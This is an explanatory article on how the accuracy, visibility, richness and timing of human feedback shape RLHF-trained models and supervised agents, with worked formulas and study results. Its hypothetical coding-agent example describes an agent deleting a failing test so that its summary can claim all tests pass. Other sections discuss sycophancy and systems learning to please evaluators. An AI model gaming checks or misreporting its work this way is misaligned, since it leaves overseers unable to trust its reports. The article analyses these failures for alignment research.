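# How the quality of human feedback and oversight affects the steering of AI systems

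## What is human feedback and oversight, and what makes it good or bad?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, which is not the same as learning to do what somebody asks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that has had only this first stage of training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president in 2006, the model names the president and then continues with unrelated text of the kind that surrounds such sentences on the web. Developers therefore have to steer the model, or get it to do what people intend, by training it further or by intervening while it works.

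Much of this steering depends on human judgement. Feedback is a person's judgement of a system's output that changes the system or its current task. Oversight is broader and includes watching, checking, approving, correcting or stopping the system's work, as well as giving feedback.

People steer AI systems both during training and during use. In training, evaluators compare or rate outputs, and the developer uses their judgements to alter the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The change lasts and affects every later user, but each judgement is one of thousands, so a careless one does little harm unless many evaluators are careless in the same way. During use, a person approves, corrects or stops a running system. A correction takes effect immediately but applies only to the current job. It does not change the parameters, so the model may later repeat the mistake.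 A single careless approval at this stage can do much more harm than a careless rating in training, for example by letting the system delete a live database.

Researchers define "oversight" differently. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" only for measures that act before or during operation, and "oversight" mostly for review after the fact or governance from above. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding all as oversight. The broader definition suits the question of steering because the same person often does all four.

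### Training on human judgements

The established way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The canonical version is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Before RLHF began, contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts in a set of about 13,000, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. RLHF itself has four steps.

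The model first produces several answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator compares them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield six and nine yield 36. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one or give an answer a numerical score.

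Next, the developer fits a reward model, a learned predictor of human judgement. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be. It has to infer them from the comparisons, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices:

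P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that an evaluator will prefer A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. This is about 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and about 1.31 if she picked B.

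In the last step, the model trains against the reward model. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. No person needs to read the answers, so evaluators influence this step only through the reward model, which generalizes from their past choices to answers they never saw. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

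The score is thus a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't record why an evaluator preferred A, so the score reflects whatever influenced evaluators, whether that was correctness, length or a confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Over-optimisation is training past the point where increases in the proxy reward still bring increases in true quality. The pattern is regular enough that researchers have fitted curves to it since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model, as Lambert explains, has improved at what the reward model measures, on new prompts as well as old. The problem is that the reward model doesn't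 measure true quality accurately.

Developers guard against this by penalizing the model for drifting from its pre-RLHF version. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from each score a term β × log(p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model in training and the model before RLHF assign to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the old model would almost never have given therefore needs a high score to offset the penalty. This keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't correct flaws in that training data.

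RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers increasingly train on the result of the check. They use human judgement, or a model's imitation of it, for what can't be checked this way, such as whether an explanation is clear, advice is sound, or a refusal was warranted.

### Annotators and users

The same calculation works on comparisons from any source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, experts, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as sources, and says that such choices determine which distinctions a reward model can learn. The main division among human sources is between people a developer pays to judge outputs and people who are using the product.

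Paid annotators follow the developer's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed guidelines for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors had to infer what the author of each prompt had wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. The team told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator's judgement therefore partly reflects the developer's policy. It is also a guess about somebody else's wishes, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, since the annotator did not write the prompt and will not be affected by the answer. Annotators are also often paid per example, which rewards speed over care.

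Users know what they wanted from an answer. They give explicit feedback by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down, or by choosing between two answers side by side. They also give implicit feedback by asking for another attempt, closing the tab or sending an angry reply. Some companies train on these signals, and others only use them to compare models. A thumbs up is harder to interpret than an annotator's ranking because it rates a single answer without comparing it to another, and it may mean that the answer was right, pleasant or just fast. Also, nobody has screened the users or told them what to look for.

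Lambert also credits John Schulman, an InstructGPT co-author, with raising the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answer. She understands the prompt best, but the answer can also flatter her opinions, so her approval may reward sycophancy, meaning agreement, flattery or validation offered in place of a useful answer.

### Supervising an agent

Oversight of AI systems in use has become harder to describe since they began to take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. It searches files, runs programs, calls other services and acts on the results. A person can inspect its trace, which is the record of its plans, reasoning text, actions and tool results. The person who set the task often also oversees the agent, and the agent's software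 stops at certain points to request their approval.

Run-time oversight and training affect each other in practice, though they are separate in principle. A company that logs which actions users approved, and how often they objected, can train its next model on that feedback. Mitchell and colleagues take seriously the possibility that poor supervision today could shape future systems in this way.

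### Five dimensions of quality

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and derived seven criteria of good feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, independence from context, precision, lack of bias, and informativeness to the model. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe how feedback goes wrong: evaluators hurry, see only part of what happened, face tasks that are too hard for them, and are fooled by persuasive output. For steering, these lists reduce to five dimensions: accuracy, how much the evaluator can see, how much the feedback conveys, its speed and frequency, and how easily the system's output can mislead the evaluator.

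Suppose a developer supervises a coding agent. She has told it to find and fix the bug that makes an online shop sometimes charge customers twice. The agent reads the code, writes a plan, edits four files, runs the tests, asks permission to change the payments database, and ends with a summary.

Her feedback is accurate if her verdict matches the facts. Suppose the repair works when one customer pays but fails when two pay at the same moment. If she approves it, her feedback is wrong, however conscientiously she gave it. More time would help with mistakes caused by inattention, but it may not help here if she does not know enough about simultaneous payments to think of the case. Casper and colleagues regard this second kind of error as a fundamental limit because it persists even when the evaluator has full information and no deadline.

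She can also judge wrongly because she didn't see the relevant fact. She might see the summary, the changed lines, or the whole trace. If one of the edits deleted a test that kept failing, the summary's claim that "all tests pass" is true, and only the changed lines show why. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that earlier analyses of RLHF assumed an evaluator who observes everything. Even with access to the whole trace, she will miss things if she has ten minutes to read several hundred steps. The reasoning text in the trace is also model output, and it may not reflect what drove the model's actions.

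The amount of information in the reviewer's feedback also matters. Clicking "reject" signals only that something is wrong with the repair. Writing "do not hide the second charge, find out why the request goes out twice" also identifies what is wrong and where to look. The problem is worse in training, because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values answers of type A at 1. She values answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, because she overlooks their merit. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will rank A higher, even though B averages 4 on her own valuations. Ratings on a scale would have preserved the difference, but people use scales inconsistently. Written comments take effort to produce and are hard to turn into a score. Casper and colleagues see a trade-off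 between the richness of feedback and its efficiency.

Speed and frequency describe how soon and how often people give feedback. If the developer reads the agent's plan and sees that it is about to work on the wrong component, one remark can save an afternoon of work. If she makes the same remark after the agent has edited four files and changed a database, those changes have to be undone, and some may be irreversible. But an agent that stops for approval before every command uses up the attention she needs for the one command that matters. In training, developers similarly have to choose how often to collect new comparisons. Waiting too long lets the model drift into kinds of text where the reward model is unreliable, but collecting too often wastes labels that are still useful for training.

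The last dimension is how easily the output can mislead her. It differs from accuracy because it concerns how often she errs when the process that produced the work favours whatever gets past her, rather than when the work took no account of her. She might catch nine in ten faults in a colleague's code, but that rate is a poor guide to how many she would catch in the work of an agent whose training rewarded reassuring summaries, tidy formatting and faults in places where reviewers seldom look, because the agent's faults would tend to be the kind she misses.

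### Two opposing claims

On one view, better feedback channels give people more practical control. Designers can improve each dimension of a channel by showing the trace, letting people comment in words, adding a checkpoint after the plan, or bringing in an expert for the payments code. Metz and colleagues argue for widening the channel in this way because pairwise comparison lets people express very little of what they want. If steering fails mainly because too little of the person's knowledge reaches the system, or reaches it too late, then a wider and faster channel should help, even as systems take on longer tasks.

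The opposing view is that more capable systems are better at catering, which means producing what wins an evaluator's approval rather than what serves the task or the person. Training rewards approval, and a more capable system can predict more precisely what an evaluator will like and what she will overlook. The system doesn't have to intend this, because outputs that please evaluators score higher and so become more frequent. Mitchell and colleagues sketch how this could happen with agents: a tired overseer approves plans that read fluently, the developer counts the approvals as success, and the next round of training produces plans that are more fluent and easier to skim. More detailed feedback might make the problem worse, since detailed comments also carry information about the person who wrote them.

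Both claims could be true, for different systems or at different levels of capability. Which one holds depends on whether a given improvement adds more to the person's ability to judge than to the system's ability to win her over. Approval ratings can't show which is happening, because they rise both when the work gets better and when the system gets better at pleasing her. An experiment needs a second measure of quality that the evaluator did not supply and the system did not train on. For the coding agent, this could be a set of hidden tests in which two customers pay at the same moment.

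## What does a model learn when its feedback is wrong?

The damage from wrong feedback depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors follow a pattern. A developer can correct for unrelated errors by collecting more labels, but when evaluators err in the same direction, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the error.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose careful evaluators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each recorded label then flips with probability e, because someone clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. A label favours A if the evaluator preferred A and the label survived, or if she preferred B and the label flipped:

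observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the noise does:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, every preference moves closer to 50% by the same factor, but the majority still prefers the same option as long as e is below 0.5. If 70% of careful evaluators prefer A, 62% of the labels will favour A at e = 0.2 and 54% at e = 0.4. A reward model trained on enough of these labels still ranks A first, though by a smaller margin. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the ranking reverses.

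Random noise therefore mainly increases the number of labels needed. The random error in an average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so the number needed to distinguish a preference from a coin toss is proportional to the inverse square of the preference's distance from one half. An error rate of e multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4. Real error rates are less uniform, since people err more often on close calls, but the same reasoning applies wherever the rate stays below one half.

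Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but not a bias that evaluators share. Suppose 30% of evaluators would prefer a confident but false answer if they checked it carefully, but 60% prefer it without checking. With 100 labels, the developer's estimate will usually fall between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 labels, it will usually fall between 59% and 61%, which is much more precise but still about 30 points too high. In general, if b is the bias, the expected squared error of the estimate is b² + (variance / n), and only the second term shrinks as n grows. The reward model then learns to give confident answers higher scores, and RLHF trains the language model to sound confident.

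### Errors in real feedback

Evaluators do share biases of this kind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed five language models to sound either assertive or cautious and uncertain, and hid the instruction from the annotators. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers marked a sample of 300 themselves as an estimate of the truth. The crowdworkers found factual errors and misstatements of the source material less often than the researchers did, by 5 to 8 percentage points for cautious answers, 11 to 16 for answers with no instruction about tone, and 17 to 22 for assertive ones. The researchers acknowledge that they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but the gap is large and widens with assertiveness.

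Checking whether annotators agree would not catch this bias, because people who are impressed by the same tone will agree with each other. In an earlier round of the same study, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors (0.64 on an index where 1 is complete agreement). Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although some of that may be because better answers are more assertive. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the commercial model Command 52B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that training on human preferences increases models' assertiveness more than their quality.

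Many research projects have trained models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. To estimate how many of its labels are wrong, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge each pair four times. In the training set, at least three of the four verdicts contradicted the human label for 20,938 of 76,256 pairs, or 27%. Another 5% were unusable because an answer was empty, the two answers were identical, the preferred answer was toxic, or GPT-4 split two against two. In one of the test sets, 42% of the labels were contradicted.

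These are rates of disagreement with GPT-4, not error rates. The prompt told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the annotators of the helpful part had judged helpfulness. The prompt also always listed the annotator's preferred answer first, so any bias GPT-4 has towards one position affected the count. A small human check in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate. People re-examined 100 random comparisons from the helpful part of the dataset and judged 13 mislabelled and 18 too close to call. If all the errors were random, an error rate of 13% would multiply the number of labels needed by 1.8, and a rate of 27% would multiply it by nearly five.

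Cleaning the data helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A strong reward model, Starling-34B, then scored their outputs. On the mixed test set, the average score rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Swapping a poor reward model for a good one in the same study changed the score by about one point. The study gives no error bars, and a model's score is a weak substitute for a human check, but the score rose in all six comparisons.

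### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

A reward model can misjudge answers even if every label is right, because it also scores answers that nobody labelled. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the size of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have taken too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The researchers then trained a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

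The gold score first rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model. It is the log(p_new / p_old) from the drift penalty, averaged over the trained model's answers. The constant α sets how much the model gains by moving, and β sets how quickly the gains fade. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at d* = e^(α/β − 1), and equals β × d* there. The predicted gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36. Cutting β to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79, so a modest improvement in the reward model lets training go much further before the gain starts to fall.

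Larger reward models did better in this way. Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β vary. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much fresh data helped a lot, but going over the same data four times did not help. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and improved less with training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. In this setup, the drift penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have.

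The decline also helps identify the kind of error in the proxies. Suppose the proxy score were the true score X plus independent noise Z. Selecting answers with high proxy scores would then partly select for high noise, and only a fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the apparent gain would be real. If the two variances were equal, the developer would get half the apparent gain. But the true score would keep rising, at least if the noise were normally distributed or bounded. It fell in the experiments, so the proxies must have had other kinds of error, such as mistakes that only show up on the unusual answers that heavy training produces.

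The experiment dates from 2022 and used GPT-3 models. Later work supports the general shape of its curve, but not necessarily the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods like DPO that train no reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. So over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model, and the logarithm in the formula may be a matter of convenience. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for language models and reward models of several sizes, but explicitly does not present its curves as a fitted law.

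The largest revision concerns the amount of feedback, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developer allows. They prove this for a simplified model in which training amounts to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the allowed KL should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that returns to feedback diminish steeply. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter.

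The same scaling holds when labels contain random noise, which fits the arithmetic at the start of this section. If noise at e = 0.4 is like throwing away 24 labels in 25, a developer with 300,000 comparisons would lose only about 14% of the achievable gain. These results don't extend to shared bias, because in both studies the gold model defines what is right, so the labels can be noisy but not systematically wrong.

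### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Liu and colleagues found what one would expect. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against four reward models of about the same size and had people compare the resulting models' answers with the preferred answers in the cleaned HH-RLHF test set.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test set | Human verdict on trained model (win / tie / lose, %) |
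|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80 / 18 / 2 |

The proxy reward during training was a misleading measure of model quality. The model trained with Beaver-7B received the highest scores but turned out worst, while the one trained with Starling-7B received the lowest scores and turned out best.

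Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported the opposite. They trained language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different points in their training. The best language models came from moderately accurate reward models. The result is weaker than the title suggests. The language models were three sizes of T5, which were small even by 2024 standards, and the most accurate reward models were right only 69% to 77% of the time. Other reward models, rather than people, judged the outputs, and their accuracies of 70% to 78% were hardly better than those of the most accurate reward models being tested. Accuracy was also confounded with how long each reward model had trained. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most accurate ones had overfitted, but did not test this directly.

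*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better explanation. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If a reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but training on those scores barely pushes the language model towards the best answer. Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over answers that the language model is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

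The researchers tested the idea with an extreme case. They compressed the scores of the ground-truth reward model without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained against it improved much more slowly than with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training against one of these flawed reward models even worked better than training against the ground truth. After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance, 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 for accuracy alone on the language model's own answers. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign means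 little.

Accuracy still matters, because it determines whether training moves the model in the right direction. With longer training against a flawed reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tried, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. If a developer instead generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, whatever its variance. The "paradox" is therefore mostly about how fast a model improves when training is limited, and it is not a reason to prefer less accurate feedback. But it does mean that a reward model's accuracy on a standard test set is a poor guide to how well it will train a particular language model, because the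 same reward model can give widely different scores to one model's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

### When a model does better than its labels

Noisy labels can produce a model that is more accurate than the labels. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a model can still be right far more than 80% of the time, because the flips follow no pattern it could learn. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether something similar happens when the errors come from a weaker judge. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels alone. The small model stood in for human evaluators and the large one for a future system more capable than they are.

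They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which compares the student with its weak supervisor and with the same large model trained on correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

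The students consistently beat their supervisors on standard language tasks. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5's performance. This required an extra term in the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident answers where they differed from the labels. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. On this task, the students' accuracy peaked partway through training and then fell as they learned to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

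*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) partly explains this result. It proves that, for a class of prediction problems with numerical answers, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels, so the gain comes from disagreement. A student that can predict its supervisor's errors perfectly will copy them. The analogy between small-model supervisors and human ones is weakest here. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model may find human errors easy to imitate because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas GPT-4 had no such familiarity with a small model's errors. Weak-to-strong generalisation helps with errors that look haphazard to the student. It offers much less protection against evaluators' consistent preference for confident answers, and less still if models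 learn which of their mistakes evaluators miss.

### Repairing the labels

If a developer has a small set of comparisons that she trusts, she can use it to search for bad labels in a large one. Min and colleagues did this with influence functions, which estimate how the error on the trusted set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

influence of comparison i = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_i

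Here g_i is the gradient of the training loss on comparison i, the direction in which changing the reward model's parameters raises that loss fastest. g_trusted is the same gradient for the trusted set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A positive value means the comparison makes the reward model worse on the trusted set. The full calculation is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated H⁻¹ and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

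One study tested a method for finding mislabelled comparisons by planting errors in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. Given one planted error and one untouched label, the method ranked the planted error as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other ways of scoring labels reached about 60% at best. The result on the original data, with no planted errors, is more convincing. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons that the method ranked as most harmful to a reward model that should value concise answers to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 comparisons chosen at random. The errors in HH-RLHF are therefore partly systematic and tend to favour longer answers.

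Flipping suspicious labels back raised accuracy on some pairs but lowered it on others. In the length experiment, accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where the better answer was the shorter one, but fell from 45% to 38% where it was the longer one. Weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, overall accuracy went from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The repair had mostly replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. The sycophancy experiment had better results. Accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on pairs where the better answer was the less sycophantic one and fell from 74% to 68% where it was the more sycophantic one. Overall it rose from about 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs. In both experiments the repair pulled the reward model towards whatever the trusted set contained, so a lopsided trusted set introduces a bias of its own.

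Without a trusted set, a developer can look for unreliable annotators by comparing them with each other. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training treats a three-to-two vote exactly like a unanimous one. Their method estimates the true preference in each comparison, giving more weight to annotators who have been reliable. It then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how often she matched those estimates, and repeats both steps. It drops comparisons that come out as ties and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators and the published default setting, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51.

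Huang and colleagues added this to three training methods, with two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two datasets. Of the 36 benchmark results, 32 improved and 4 fell, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. The typical gain was modest. With DPO on Llama 3, for example, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from re-estimating the labels, which raised the share of comparisons treated as ties from 12% to 29%. The largest gains came where the original training had made the model much worse. One method had cut Llama 3's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%, and the repair raised it only to 26.1%.

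The method has access only to the annotators' votes, not to the truth, so it judges an annotator's reliability by whether she agrees with the others. That works against carelessness. But if most annotators fall for an assertive tone, the one who checks the facts will look unreliable, and the method will reduce her influence. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match her real preference, given what she knows. In a setting where annotators were likely to judge badly, the resulting preference models put more weight on factual accuracy than standard ones did. The adjustment can in principle correct an error that every annotator makes, but the developer has to know in advance which questions the annotators can't judge. Asking annotators to explain their choices might supply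 some of that knowledge, since their explanations also show what they checked.

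## Does richer feedback from people improve training?

A pairwise comparison doesn't record the evaluator's reason, so the reward model has to infer it from many other comparisons. An evaluator who also marks the faulty sentence, or writes a paragraph about it, supplies some of the reason directly. In most experiments, this extra feedback produced better reward models or better language models from the same number of examples. There is less evidence that it does so for the same amount of human time, and the most detailed experiment used language models in place of human experts.

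### Capacity and usable information

In information theory, an evaluator who picks one of N possible answers conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, and conveys that much only if all N answers were equally likely beforehand.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two outputs | 2 | 1 bit |
| Ranking of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Score from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
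| Critique of 100 words, from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 1,000¹⁰⁰ | about 1,000 bits |

A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons but less than six bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The upper bounds are a poor guide to how much a model can learn, partly because feedback is noisy. If evaluators flip a fraction e of their comparisons at random, each comparison conveys at most 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits, which is only 0.28 bits at e = 0.2. Noise removes even more information from scores. Suppose the true quality of a set of stories varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 4.5. If both are normally distributed, a score conveys ½ log₂(1 + 10²/4.5²), or about 1.3 bits instead of 6.6. The error in this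 example is realistic. When Ye and Benton (2026) had a strong language model grade the same work repeatedly in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

A developer also learns little from feedback they could have predicted, however many bits it could have carried. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that randomly chosen pairs often produce redundant comparisons. Its method pairs outputs with similar records, as a Swiss chess tournament pairs players, and favours the pairs whose result should be most informative. This gave better results with substantially fewer annotations. A developer can therefore learn more from evaluators by choosing more carefully what to ask them, without requiring longer answers.

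The problem with written critiques is that reinforcement learning needs a number, and converting a critique into one loses detail. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a comment that some code is a good start but could be more efficient. Turning this into a score such as 6 out of 10 discards the part about efficiency.

Richer feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs, if the learner can use it. Someone guessing a four-digit code may need 10,000 attempts if she is told only "right" or "wrong", but at most ten if she is also told which digits are right. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, learning from language feedback is never harder than learning from rewards and is exponentially more efficient in some environments. One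 assumption is that the learner has a verifier that can interpret the feedback. Comments on an essay are much vaguer than "the third digit is wrong", so the theorem doesn't show how much language feedback usually helps.

### Correcting a proxy with written feedback

Ye and Benton, of Stanford and Anthropic, tested whether written feedback could get more out of a small amount of expert time. They chose two tasks that a computer can't check automatically: writing short stories of about 1,000 words, and planning the best first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal. An expert can judge this work but can't read every output that training produces, so a cheaper proxy graded the outputs during training and the expert corrected the proxy.

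The researchers trained a language model in cycles. They used reinforcement learning against the proxy's scores, then paused to collect new expert critiques of the model's latest outputs, updated the proxy with them, and resumed training. In one version, they checked about every 50 steps whether the expert's scores had started to fall, the sign of over-optimisation, and updated the proxy if they had. In another, they updated it at fixed intervals.

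The "experts" were language models. Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued stories by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer. The model that wrote the outputs was also the starting point for the proxy. Each expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100.

To find the best attainable result, the researchers trained each model directly on the expert's scores for on the order of 100,000 outputs. This raised the models' average score from the expert by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table gives the share of this gain that each cheaper method recovered.

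| Proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert correction | 8% | 39% |
| Corrected through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on smaller sets of critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the largest sets | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

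Changing only the proxy's prompt had limited success. In the main version, a strong model used ten expert critiques to write a grading guide for the proxy. The researchers generated 10 or 20 guides and kept the three that best matched the expert's judgments. The first guide helped Qwen3-8B, but later revisions added almost nothing, and Haiku 4.5 did no better with the guides than without them. Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, worked much better but needed thousands of critiques. Fine-tuning on only a small number made the Qwen proxy agree less with the expert.

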